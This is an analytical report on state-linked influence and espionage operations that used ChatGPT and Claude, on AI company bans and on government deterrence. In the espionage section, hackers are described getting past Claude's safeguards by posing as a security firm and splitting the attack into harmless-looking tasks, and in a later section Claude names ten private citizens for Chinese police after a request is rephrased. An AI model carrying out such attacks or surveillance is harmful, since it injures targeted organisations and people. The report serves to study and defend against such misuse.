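On 10 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to Chinese operators. One group posed as Americans who blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the group's operators probably worked for a private technology company whose clients included provincial governments. They asked ChatGPT for comments and comic strips based on genuine news reports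 about power prices, then posted them on X with links to the reports. The other group attacked American tariffs and technology policy, and told ChatGPT to draw President Trump but never Xi Jinping.

Neither the tariff campaign nor the data centre campaign reached a real audience. OpenAI put the tariff campaign in Category 1 and found no meaningful spread of the data centre campaign beyond the campaign's own accounts. X had already suspended many of the accounts linking the tariff campaign to a wider network, without prompting from OpenAI.

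A ban might not trouble such a contractor much, because the data centre group already treated bans as routine before it received this one. A work report it had uploaded to ChatGPT advised staff to keep backup accounts, run accounts separately so that Facebook would not notice the coordination, and plan for the platform's enforcement from the start.

An exposed operation's return would also be hard to recognise, because several Chinese operators take on the same tasks. The data centre group tried to get ChatGPT to insult the dissident Li Ying, known as "Teacher Li", but ChatGPT refused. OpenAI had reported in February that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement was harassing the same man. An account in the tariff campaign shared pictures of the Philippine president that another Chinese operation had posted in 2025, but OpenAI did not think this was enough to connect the two campaigns. Continued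 harassment of Li would therefore be weak evidence of whether this company has stopped, and he may not notice if it does.

### The institute in Israel

The International Burke Institute presented itself as a community of experts with a street address in Israel, and listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among them. It published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. On 25 August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported that people in Russia had been using ChatGPT to promote the institute. They wrote posts for X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, and told ChatGPT to remove any sign that the writer was Russian.

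OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles, and 34 were copies from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. ChatGPT did not write the articles. A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

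Most of the posts had few views, although the related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category 3.

OpenAI banned the accounts and shared information with Meta, which disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram. Brandt, a former director of the American government's centre on foreign malign influence, reported in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that within days the institute had issued an angry, unsigned statement disputing the press coverage, and that its website was still online and adding new material. Brandt also noted that the website still listed UNICEF as a partner, though UNICEF had denied it.

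The operators lost one tool for writing promotional posts and some accounts for publishing them. They kept the domain, copied articles and index that made the institute look credible. The bans on RT's and the Social Design Agency's websites did more damage at first, because governments could order the sites blocked or seize their domains.

### Dark Clark

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced bans on a group of Russian accounts that had run influence campaigns across Latin America. It called the operation "Dark Clark", after Mia Clark, a fake person who apparently controlled a think tank called the Social Research Center. The center claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. Under Clark's name, the operation hired and paid real researchers there, and the evidence suggests that they did not know who employed them. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian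 Influence Operation* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the center published more than 60 articles, many of them original work.

The campaign that earned the Category 5 rating began in May 2026 with an email. The operators claimed to have sent it to schools in Lima while posing as the regional education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews, and many Ukrainian nationalists still admire him. At least one school held such an event, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The Peruvian press covered it, and a Polish outlet picked up the story in early July. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting a ban on entry for people who profess support for Bandera.

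The operation relied on a convincing email, a few cooperative head teachers and a dispute between Poles and Ukrainians that long predates AI. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors. In most cases OpenAI did not see operators use it to make campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In other campaigns, operators asked ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that at least some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

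The operators' reports to their superiors give a rare but unreliable inside view. OpenAI found that the operators claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, much as the Social Design Agency had exaggerated its results to the Kremlin. The evidence is stronger for the Peruvian case than for the others because the newspaper stories and the politician's reaction exist outside the reports.

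Earlier exposure may have failed to stop the people behind Dark Clark. OpenAI found signs of a link between them and Politology, also known as La Compañía, which journalists describe as a successor to Prigozhin's influence operations. The Argentine government publicly accused La Compañía of spreading Russian disinformation in June 2025. In February 2026, the journalism group Forbidden Stories and its partners used leaked files to report that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, had taken it over, and they identified more than 60 of its operatives. The emails to schools in Lima went out about three months later.

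The link between Dark Clark and Politology is uncertain. Part of the evidence is that Dark Clark's operators claimed credit for earlier stunts linked to Politology, including a made-up story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. But people who habitually claim others' work could have claimed those stunts too. The operators also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner, which either employees or rivals might do. If they did work for Politology, neither Argentina's accusation nor the leak ended its work in the region, and the operation was another descendant of an organisation that American prosecutors first charged in 2018.

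OpenAI gave the authorities information about Dark Clark. The press reported on the case within days of the bans, too early to know whether the operators would return.

### The fake journalists

Alongside Dark Clark, OpenAI reported an Iranian operation that it called "Bogus Bylines". The operators invented seven journalists, wrote long articles in English about the war between the United States and Iran, and used ChatGPT to polish the articles and draft emails offering them to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers.

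OpenAI thought a commercial contractor was probably responsible but could not identify it, so there was nobody for a government to charge or sanction. The Middle East Monitor, which had published at least 21 of the articles under four names, took down the author pages. But posts by one of the personas were still on the community pages of Daily Kos, an American site that lets anyone contribute, when NPR reported the story.

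### The espionage campaign run with Claude

The most serious known state use of a commercial AI model was an espionage campaign. On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded.

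The hackers told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing its clients' defences. They also split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign, from finding weaknesses to sorting the stolen data, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or described public information as secret, so the hackers had to check its results.

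Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September, banned the accounts over the next ten days, and notified the victims and the authorities. China's foreign ministry rejected the accusation. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical details that governments usually provide when they name a group, which would have let other defenders look for the same hackers.

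The US House Homeland Security Committee invited Anthropic's chief executive to a hearing, and one of the company's researchers testified on 17 December. Anthropic had named a state but no individual, company or military unit, so prosecutors and sanctions officials would have had to identify the operators themselves. By the end of the year, no government had publicly charged or sanctioned anyone over the campaign.

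Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, which ended that group's access through them. What the group did next is not public. Other hackers went on using the same tools. In October 2026, Bot Mutiny relayed a report that a Chinese-speaking attacker had used Claude agents against South Korean banks. It did not link the attacker to any government.

### Did AI raise the impact?

For influence operations, the best evidence comes from comparing what the operators did with AI against what spread.

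| Operation | Main use of ChatGPT | What carried it furthest | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech and tariffs (China) | Comments and cartoons | Nothing | 1 |
| Bogus Bylines, comments (Iran) | Batches of social media comments | Nothing | 2 |
| Stop News (Russia) | Articles and video scripts | Fake news sites and video channels | 2 |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Promotional posts | Telegram channels | 3 |
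| Bogus Bylines, articles (Iran) | Polishing articles and emails to editors | Editors of real outlets | 4 |
| Dark Clark (Russia) | Reports to superiors | A forged email to schools | 5 |

The two Iranian rows are the most informative because the same people used the same model for both comments and articles. The comments drew few likes or replies, while the articles reached the readers of a dozen publications because editors accepted them. OpenAI also concludes from its 30 cases that operations that placed stories in real news media tended to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* likewise found that some AI-assisted operations mostly mass-produce provocative, low-quality material that hardly anyone engages with.

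AI may still have helped the articles get past editors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have "struggled a lot more" a few years ago to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. He is probably right about the number of articles, but less so about getting published at all. In 2019 FireEye described a network, probably serving Iranian interests, that had already used fake American identities to place letters and guest columns in American newspapers.

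A 2025 PNAS Nexus study by Linvill and other Clemson researchers provides better evidence on volume. It examined DCWeekly, one of the fake news sites linked to Dougan, before and after the site began writing articles with an OpenAI model. The site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and people who read samples in a survey experiment found the later ones no less persuasive. The study did not test whether more people saw the articles, and most of these operations fail to reach many people.

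OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* concludes that Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI made some of the work easier. The Social Research Center closely matched a fake news outlet that people linked to the Internet Research Agency ran in 2020. Both hired unsuspecting freelancers.

Using AI also helped investigators find some of these operations. The institute in Israel came to light because its promoters used ChatGPT, and OpenAI traced their posts back to the website. Dark Clark's operators typed their claims of success into the product of an American company that was looking for them. Linvill thinks they were using AI to save themselves work, "but in this case it helped get them caught". Operators who learn from this could run AI on their own servers, as CGE did in 2024.

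## Can AI companies deny states what governments cannot punish?

An AI company can cut a state operation off from its model within days, without knowing the operators' names or waiting for them to visit a country that would arrest them. But it can only withdraw its own product. Operators can open new accounts, move to another company or download an open-weight model, and some have done each of these. A ban therefore does little to hinder a team that mainly wants fluent social media posts. It probably hinders hackers more, because a better model makes more difference to their work.

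### What a company can do

Enforcement starts with software that flags suspicious requests, and investigators then examine the accounts behind them. Operators mostly ask for ordinary things, such as a translation, code or a website, so OpenAI looks for patterns in an account's behaviour instead of judging single requests.

Even a very accurate detector would mostly flag honest people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of a company's 100 million users work on state operations, and that its software catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one honest user in a thousand. It would flag 900 operators and about 100,000 honest users. If the company banned everyone flagged, more than 99% of those banned would be honest. The company therefore needs investigators to check flagged accounts, which limits how many operations it can pursue and means that staff will read some honest users' conversations.

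A company can, without a court's approval, ban any user who breaches its terms of use, so a ban is much faster than an indictment. But a user banned by mistake usually has nobody outside the company to appeal to.

Bans on single accounts are easy to get around. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. When Anthropic shut down nearly 5,000 accounts it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second set. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and ban all its accounts at once.

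Companies also warn one another. OpenAI found accounts, possibly North Korean, fixing code that contained web addresses for unknown malware. It passed the addresses to a scanning service, and several security companies' products now detect the malware, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025). If a warning is wrong, an honest user might lose accounts at several companies.

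Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China or Russia. Refusing a whole country is simple to administer, but it shuts out students and dissidents along with the police, and state operators still get in by disguising their location. RTÉ reported that the absence of ChatGPT had spurred the growth of Chinese models. China's censorship would probably have kept American chatbots out anyway, but if RTÉ is right, the companies' refusal helped create substitutes that now make it less effective.

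In September 2025 Anthropic extended its sales restrictions to Chinese-controlled firms outside China. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) applies the restrictions to any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported country, including any firm more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. Anthropic's reason was that such companies can be legally required to share data or help intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. The threshold resembles the Treasury's rule on firms at least half owned by sanctioned persons, but it applies even if none of the owners is on a sanctions list.

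To apply the rule, Anthropic has to know who owns its customers, which is hard to establish where company registers are incomplete. The rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that an Anthropic executive had discussed the lost revenue with the Financial Times. Honest users, such as engineers at a Chinese firm's Singapore office, also lose out.

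The ownership rule works only against firms that buy access in their own name, which covert operators don't do. It also doesn't cover contractors in other countries. A French advertising agency ran one of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's 2026 report, and an Istanbul technology company was linked to another.

Anthropic can also require users to prove their identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as someone reselling its service or connecting from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. This check is hardest on people with good reasons to stay anonymous. For example, the software may detect much the same signs from an Iranian journalist who writes under a pseudonym as from an Iranian propagandist.

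Suing is the slowest option. In January 2025 Microsoft sued ten members of a foreign group it calls Storm-2139 over a scheme to bypass the safeguards on its AI service, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025). An American civil court, unlike a criminal court, can rule against a defendant who never appears, and it can order American firms to hand over the web addresses the defendant uses. But the company must present its evidence in public, and foreign governments are mostly immune from such suits.

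### What a company can see

Governments usually need an informant, an intercept or a leak to learn how an influence contractor works, but some operators reveal it to OpenAI by using ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes status reports on "cyber special operations" that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit. One report put 300 operators in a single province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. Another counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or less than 0.3%, had drawn more than 300 shares or comments. The police would probably not have published such a low success rate.

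Other operators have been as careless. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to draft employment contracts requiring radio staff to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia, and to score the staff for dismissal. Iranian propagandists hid their location when they signed up for Claude but then named their institutions and jobs in conversation.

An AI company may also see an operation earlier than anyone else, because it can see operators choosing targets and writing the material, whereas social media platforms usually notice an operation when its posts are already circulating. But the company can't follow the material once it leaves its service, so its investigators have to search the internet for matching posts. One of the Chinese user's reports mentioned a hashtag that called the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi a "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI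 found it in small numbers on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October 2025, when the user was reporting on the campaign. The match shows that the campaign was real, but it doesn't confirm that the province had 300 operators, because officials may exaggerate to their bosses.

The company also often can't tell whom the operator works for. A police officer, a contractor and a student at a police academy may all use the same official vocabulary. OpenAI saw such vocabulary in requests from the Chinese group that attacked American tariffs, but could not establish which institution the operators belonged to. It declined to attribute a set of Korean-language accounts to North Korea, although their activity fitted what researchers know about the country's hackers.

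Anthropic attaches levels of confidence to its judgments, as intelligence agencies do. It had low confidence that a contractor, rather than Chinese state security itself, was behind an attempt to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria. It linked a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood to officials of the United Arab Emirates with high confidence. In that case, the operator's instructions named the officials who were to receive the work. Prosecutors could often settle such questions by demanding bank and phone records, which an AI company has no power to demand.

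### What a ban takes away

A banned operator loses the difference between the banned model and the next best one, plus the trouble of switching:

loss = value with the banned model − value with the substitute + cost of switching

Suppose an operation is worth 10 to a government if it uses the banned model and 8 if it uses the best substitute, and switching reduces the value by another 1. The government's loss is 10 − 8 + 1 = 3. These numbers and those in the table are illustrative. The table shows how much the answer depends on the situation.

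| Situation | Banned model | Best substitute | Switching | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every American company refuses, so the operator uses an open-weight model | 10 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Only one American company refuses | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The operator only needs short comments | 10 | 9.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Hackers need AI agents that can work alone for hours | 10 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| The operator's finished system already runs on its own model | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

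In the inequality from the first section, this loss reduces B, the benefit of the operation. That matters most for Russia and Iran, which expect to stay under sanctions whatever they do online, because a ban lowers the benefit even when a new punishment would change nothing. A ban may still not stop them. With the first row's numbers, the operation is worth 7 after the ban, and the heavily sanctioned state in the earlier example expected only 2 in extra punishment, so it would go ahead. A government that expected 8 in extra punishment would have gone ahead before the ban but not after it.

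The operator can also return to the same service under another name. If it loses 0.5 by returning, the ban sets it back only 0.5, rather than the 3 it would lose by switching to a worse model. Identity checks can increase the loss from returning, but once that loss passes 3 the operator will switch instead, so stricter checks would burden honest users without hurting the operator any further. Catching the operator repeatedly works better, since six bans at 0.5 each add up to the same loss as switching.

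In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the strongest American models by some months. An operator who loses an American model today can probably download one about as good within a year, so a ban delays the operator by roughly as long as open-weight models take to catch up. American models will also have improved by then, which matters to a hacker whose targets defend themselves with the newest tools, but much less to someone writing fake comments, because readers do not get harder to fool every few months.

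The choice of model seems to matter little for social media posts. A Russian content farm linked to the Rybar network asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single request, and OpenAI found six of them on X. The most viewed got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827 followers. The same model wrote both, so the difference probably came from the accounts.

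With one exception, a case of copying, the operators in Anthropic's 2026 report used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus rather than the more capable Fable and Mythos. The relevant comparison is therefore often between an open-weight model and a mid-level American one, and the capability gap between those is smaller. Stronger safeguards may partly explain the operators' choice of models. Researchers at the Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. One company's safeguards can't achieve much if its competitors' are weak.

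Chinese services can also be better substitutes than their own models would allow, because some may be passing requests to Claude. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude in July 2026, including requests from someone handling data for a Russian defence agency and from engineers building a case system for Chinese police. It also reported that Moonshot, another Chinese company, forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. Anthropic competes with both companies, so it gains from the accusation. If it is right, an operator who leaves Claude for a Chinese service may still be getting Claude's answers, and Anthropic may still be reading the operator's questions. This doesn't apply to operators who run a model on their own machines.

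### Who has switched

The best-documented switch was between two American companies. In 2024 OpenAI banned an influence operation it called "A2Z". In spring 2025 Anthropic reported that it had banned a commercial operator who used Claude to direct more than a hundred fake social media accounts for paying clients. OpenAI later linked both operations to the same actor. The dates suggest that the actor moved to Claude after losing access to ChatGPT, although it may have been using both all along. Either way, it kept operating after OpenAI's ban.

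A Kenyan operation was similar. After OpenAI warned Anthropic about an operator who kept returning to ChatGPT, Anthropic looked for related activity and found someone using Claude to write batches of 50 tweets praising a government minister. Anthropic found no evidence that the government was involved. The warning helped Anthropic remove the account, and the tweets never spread beyond the network that posted them.

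The evidence about Chinese models is less complete. In 2025 OpenAI banned Chinese-speaking accounts that had used ChatGPT to write deceptive emails aimed at Taiwan's chip industry and American universities, among others. The operators had also asked how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, but OpenAI could not tell whether they did. According to the status reports from the Chinese province, teams there had tried DeepSeek and Qwen models on local machines, but OpenAI could not confirm this either.

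Those reports also describe a campaign that apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it. In mid-October 2025 the user asked for help planning the campaign against Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. About two weeks after the refusal, the user returned with a status report on the campaign. The user reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, which probably did much more damage than ChatGPT's refusal to draft a plan. None of the campaign's YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views.

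Some governments use an American model to build a system and a local one to run it. Suspected Chinese operators asked ChatGPT to fix the code of a tool for monitoring protests abroad, and the code mostly specified Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, for the monitoring. In Mali, a consultant used a Claude subscription to design a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the ban was much less useful than it would have been before the work was finished, because the platform ran on a local model and kept working.

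Despite these alternatives, the Chinese contractors whom OpenAI exposed in June 2026 had disguised their location and used ChatGPT for a campaign against American data centres. OpenAI could not say why they preferred it to a Chinese model. Perhaps it wrote better English or the staff were used to it. They thought it was worth some risk of exposure, so losing it must have been some setback.

### Can outsiders trust the companies' reports?

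Almost all this evidence comes from companies assessing their own work. They choose which cases to publish. Anthropic presents its cases as the most notable ones it found, so those cases cannot show how common misuse is. Only the companies have the conversations, so outsiders had no way to check OpenAI's 2025 conclusion that its models had given hackers no new abilities. OpenAI also has a stake in some of the cases it reports. Its June 2026 report dealt partly with accounts that had spread false claims about a ChatGPT data leak, and with a campaign against the data centres its business depends on.

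Outsiders can still check some of what the companies report, since the fake posts and websites are public. The reports also contain admissions that a company interested only in its image would have left out. Anthropic wrote that Claude refused to produce a report for Chinese police in one case, but named ten private citizens for the police to control after the user rephrased the request. In another case, Claude complied over many sessions and nothing stopped it.

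These admissions make the cases more believable, but they can't show how many operations the companies miss. Anthropic found the operator in the Central African Republic only after a tip from the research group All Eyes on Wagner. Brandt wants AI companies to publish such reports regularly, as social media companies do, so that journalists can follow up leads and other companies can act on them. Figures on how many banned operators came back, and how soon, would be especially useful because they would show how well bans work.

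Each company can also report only on its own models, apart from what it learns about others when operators use several at once. OpenAI found out about the Llama surveillance tool only because the tool's builders asked ChatGPT to fix the code. It connected "A2Z" to the later operation because Anthropic had published its findings. But an operator who uses only a model on a private server will not appear in any company's report.

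Like a detailed indictment, a company's report may teach operators what to avoid. OpenAI caught a scam network asking ChatGPT to remove long dashes after people had been discussing them online for months as a sign of AI writing. Technical details can now go out of date even faster. Anthropic found that a Russian espionage group had set AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it, so a published description of one version might be useless within hours.

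Companies can limit the damage from disclosure by sharing technical details privately and publishing only a general account, although outsiders then have less to check. Operators also don't always learn from these disclosures. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had read a Chinese user's status reports, but the Russians behind Dark Clark were still using ChatGPT to write reports for their superior at least three months later, when they claimed credit for the emails to schools in Lima.

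## What could governments do to make the threat of punishment credible?

A threat can deter a government only if the government believes it will be punished if it acts and spared if it doesn't. Since January 2025 the United States has made both harder to believe. It has closed or shrunk the offices that traced foreign influence operations, and it reportedly dropped one set of sanctions on China to protect a trade deal. Britain and the EU have punished more influence operators in that time, though often years after the acts. The most promising reforms would tie each penalty to a particular act. Such rules are easy to write, but it is hard for a government to carry out its threat when it wants something else from the accused state.

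### Who still punishes influence operations?

Early in 2025 the US attorney general, Pam Bondi, disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and limited enforcement of the law requiring foreign agents to register, according to the political reform group Issue One. The task force had investigated foreign deception campaigns and passed warnings to state officials and social media companies, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation that April. The intelligence agencies also scaled back their Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had uncovered an Iranian effort against Trump, and moved many of its duties to other offices. In March 2026 the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment left out foreign threats to American elections for the first time since Russia's 2016 operation, CNN reported.

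Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth also reportedly told Cyber Command in early 2025 to halt offensive operations against Russia. A commentary published a year later by CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes a "de facto absence of US cyber deterrence". In April 2025 Trump fired General Tim Haugh, the head of Cyber Command, who had led operations against Russian meddling. Haugh told CNN (2026) that direct guidance from Trump's first administration had driven that work.

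American prosecutors still charge Russian agents, but for conduct other than influence operations. *DOJ charges Russian agents with plotting attacks, including in US* (Lucas, 2026) quotes a September 2026 indictment that describes the accused network as "one arm" of Russia's apparatus for attacks abroad. In November a grand jury indicted Igor D'iu, a Russian already in custody. The Justice Department's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026) alleges that he entered the United States illegally to follow employees of a Silicon Valley defence company that had helped Ukraine.

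One prosecution since January 2025 concerns an influence operation. In May 2026 prosecutors charged Eileen Wang, mayor of Arcadia, a city near Los Angeles. According to the Justice Department's *Arcadia, California, Mayor Federally Charged with Acting as Illegal Agent*, Wang and an associate, Yaoning Sun, ran a website that looked like a local news source for Chinese Americans and posted what Chinese officials told them to. When one official sent an article denying genocide in Xinjiang, Wang posted it within minutes. She also edited an article at an official's request and sent back a screenshot showing 15,128 views. Wang pleaded guilty and resigned, as the law firm Wiley reported in *Former CA Mayor Pleads Guilty to Acting as a Chinese Agent* (2026). Sun is serving a four-year prison sentence.

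The case is a warning to other Americans, who could go to prison for similar conduct. It is a much weaker warning to the Chinese government, because prosecutors announced no charges against the officials who sent the articles. The conduct also ended in 2022, so the case is poor evidence of how the US government would treat a new campaign.

The Treasury still sanctions people over other state schemes. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, for instance, names ten people and one entity that helped North Korean IT workers defraud American companies. But the department does not appear to have sanctioned anyone over an influence operation since 31 December 2024. The main measures against influence operators since then are these:

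| Date | Government | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | UK | Sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE) |
| December 2025 | EU | Sanctions on John Mark Dougan, who runs fake news sites from Moscow |
| December 2025 | US | Reward offered for information on Emennet Pasargad's manager |
| March 2026 | EU | Sanctions on Emennet Pasargad |
| March 2026 | US | Seizure of four web domains that Iran's intelligence ministry used |
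| May 2026 | US | Charge against Eileen Wang |
| May 2026 | UK | Sanctions on 49 staff of the Social Design Agency |
| November 2026 | EU | Sanctions on the Social Design Agency and 24 people who work for it |

The European sanctions mostly hit organisations that Washington had already punished. Britain sanctioned CGE eleven months after the US Treasury did, and the EU sanctioned Emennet Pasargad more than four years after the American charges. Europe will run out of such targets, and if American investigators look less hard for new contractors, it will depend more on its own investigators, such as France's VIGINUM, and on what AI companies find.

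China has the clearest reason to doubt an American threat. Just Security's *America’s Cyber Retreat Is Undermining Indo-Pacific Security* (2025) reports that on 3 December 2025 the White House backed away from sanctioning China's Ministry of State Security over the vast Salt Typhoon hacking campaign, reportedly to preserve the trade truce Trump and Xi had struck in October.

### Threaten first, and say what would end the penalty

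Nguyen wants governments to threaten sanctions before they impose them. Under her guidelines, officials should check that they have communicated the threat clearly and given the accused time to change their behaviour. They should also consider whether an indictment alone might be enough, which in her theory depends on the hackers' motive. If it might, they should impose sanctions only for another purpose, such as disrupting a business.

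The deterrence condition from the first section supports her. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government expects a benefit of 8 from an operation and faces a penalty, C, of 20. It holds back when the extra expected penalty, (p1 − p0) × C, exceeds 8.

| Situation | Chance of the penalty if it acts (p1) | Chance if it holds back (p0) | Extra expected penalty | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
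| Sanctions already imposed for good | 1 | 1 | 0 | Goes ahead |
| Sanctions threatened, and the threat is believed | 0.6 | 0.1 | 10 | Holds back |
| Sanctions threatened, but officials have backed down before | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4 | Goes ahead |
| Sanctions imposed, with an even chance of removal if it stops | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | Holds back |

A state has nothing to gain by stopping its misconduct if the penalty is permanent. But a threat works better than an imposed penalty only while the other side believes it. The 2015 agreement, which China negotiated while the White House held sanctions back, is the best evidence for Nguyen's advice. Washington also held sanctions back in December 2025, but that rewarded China for keeping a trade deal and gave it no reason to conclude that less hacking would earn the same treatment.

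Officials have to decide which acts the threat covers. The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* (2025), a Washington think tank's report on a Microsoft-funded project, asks governments to name the behaviour they want to deter, and says they will almost certainly fail if they try to deter everything. Governments have generally preferred to stay vague, on the theory that rivals who don't know where the line is will keep well away from it. Stimson thinks vagueness invites rivals to probe until something provokes a response. The record supports Stimson's view, since Russia and Iran have spent a decade testing what they can get away with. In the model, a clear list raises p1 for the acts on it, and lowers p0 if governments don't punish acts that aren't on it.

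Governments rarely say plainly that they would take a name off a sanctions list if an influence campaign stopped, which is the offer in the table's last row. Stimson counts incentives and assurances as part of deterrence, and Computer Weekly reports that the RUSI sanctions taskforce asked governments to be more specific about their goals. To make this offer, a government would say which campaign had to stop, for how long, and who would check. None of the states in the earlier sections is known to have ended an influence operation to get a name off a list, but none seems to have had a clear offer either.

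The offer of delisting would be worth little to the Kremlin, which would remain under sanctions over Ukraine. It could mean much more to the 49 Social Design Agency employees on the British sanctions list. A translator who hopes to work abroad, for example, may well leave the agency in return for delisting. It is also easier to check that one person has changed jobs than that a state has stopped spreading disinformation.

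Warnings give the target time to prepare. A leak gave Stark Industries twelve days' notice of its EU sanctions listing, and the company had moved part of its network even earlier. So governments should probably warn the ministry that commissions an operation but not the company that hosts it.

### Speed, suppliers and allies

The American seizures of March 2026 show how much response times can vary within a single case. On 11 March, an Iranian persona called Handala Hack used its website to claim a destructive attack on an American medical technology company. Eight days later, the Justice Department announced that it had seized the site. It also announced the seizure of a site where Iran's intelligence ministry had published documents stolen from the Albanian government in July 2022, three years and eight months earlier. Only the Handala seizure came soon enough that Tehran could see it as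 a response to a recent operation.

Lausberg proposes two ways to speed up the EU's response. Governments could expose an operation first, give its possible targets technical advice, and add sanctions once they have the evidence and the votes. They could also drop the requirement that all 27 member states agree to sanctions, or let a smaller group act with Britain. Exposing the operation first also fits Nguyen's advice, because the time before sanctions can serve as the warning. Dropping the unanimity requirement is much less likely, because all 27 would have to agree to it.

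Deadlines can also help officials resist pressure to neglect a case. The 2018 American election order already sets them. If it is still in force, the director of national intelligence must assess foreign interference in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 by 18 December, and a report on the effects of any interference is due by 1 February 2027. But the order can't ensure that officials investigate thoroughly, and the agencies have fewer people doing this work than in 2024.

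Lausberg and the RUSI taskforce both want governments to pursue enablers more. In the deterrence condition, this mainly reduces B by making the operation more expensive or less effective, so it can help even against a state that already expects sanctions. The earlier cases suggest that pursuing enablers takes police action as well as sanctions listings. The Strategist's *Washington’s 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations* describes a case that combined these measures. Australia, the United States and Britain sanctioned Zservers, a hosting company, after an offensive cyber operation, while Dutch authorities seized its equipment in Amsterdam.

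Working with allies raises C and makes it harder for a sanctioned firm to find a new supplier in another country. According to DIGIT, British officials on the taskforce said that one country's sanctions rarely achieve much and work best alongside American ones. Coordinating sanctions has become harder since Washington began leaving the bodies that organise such work. The Record (2026) reported in February that American officials were asking allies for coordinated responses while withdrawing from several of these bodies, including Europe's Hybrid Threat Centre. A State Department official said the withdrawals were meant to remove duplication.

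Joint statements alone probably do little. At a workshop in Geneva in May 2026, speakers thought that the effect of public accusations on states' behaviour was unclear and perhaps waning, according to Stimson Center's *Attribution and Responsive Action* (2026). Some governments don't want to make such accusations, and those in South-East Asia may prefer to complain privately or to describe an attack without naming the country behind it. Allies would achieve more by agreeing a common penalty in advance, but each would have to put its own trade at risk. According to Stimson's 2025 report, this is the usual sticking point, because policymakers are often unwilling to accept the downsides of penalties that would make a difference.

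### What could a red line for AI say?

The use of AI in an influence operation would be a bad threshold for punishing a state. It would cover thousands of cartoons and comments that nobody reads, and the use of AI would be hard to prove once operators ran a model on their own servers. It would also exclude the same campaign if people wrote it by hand.

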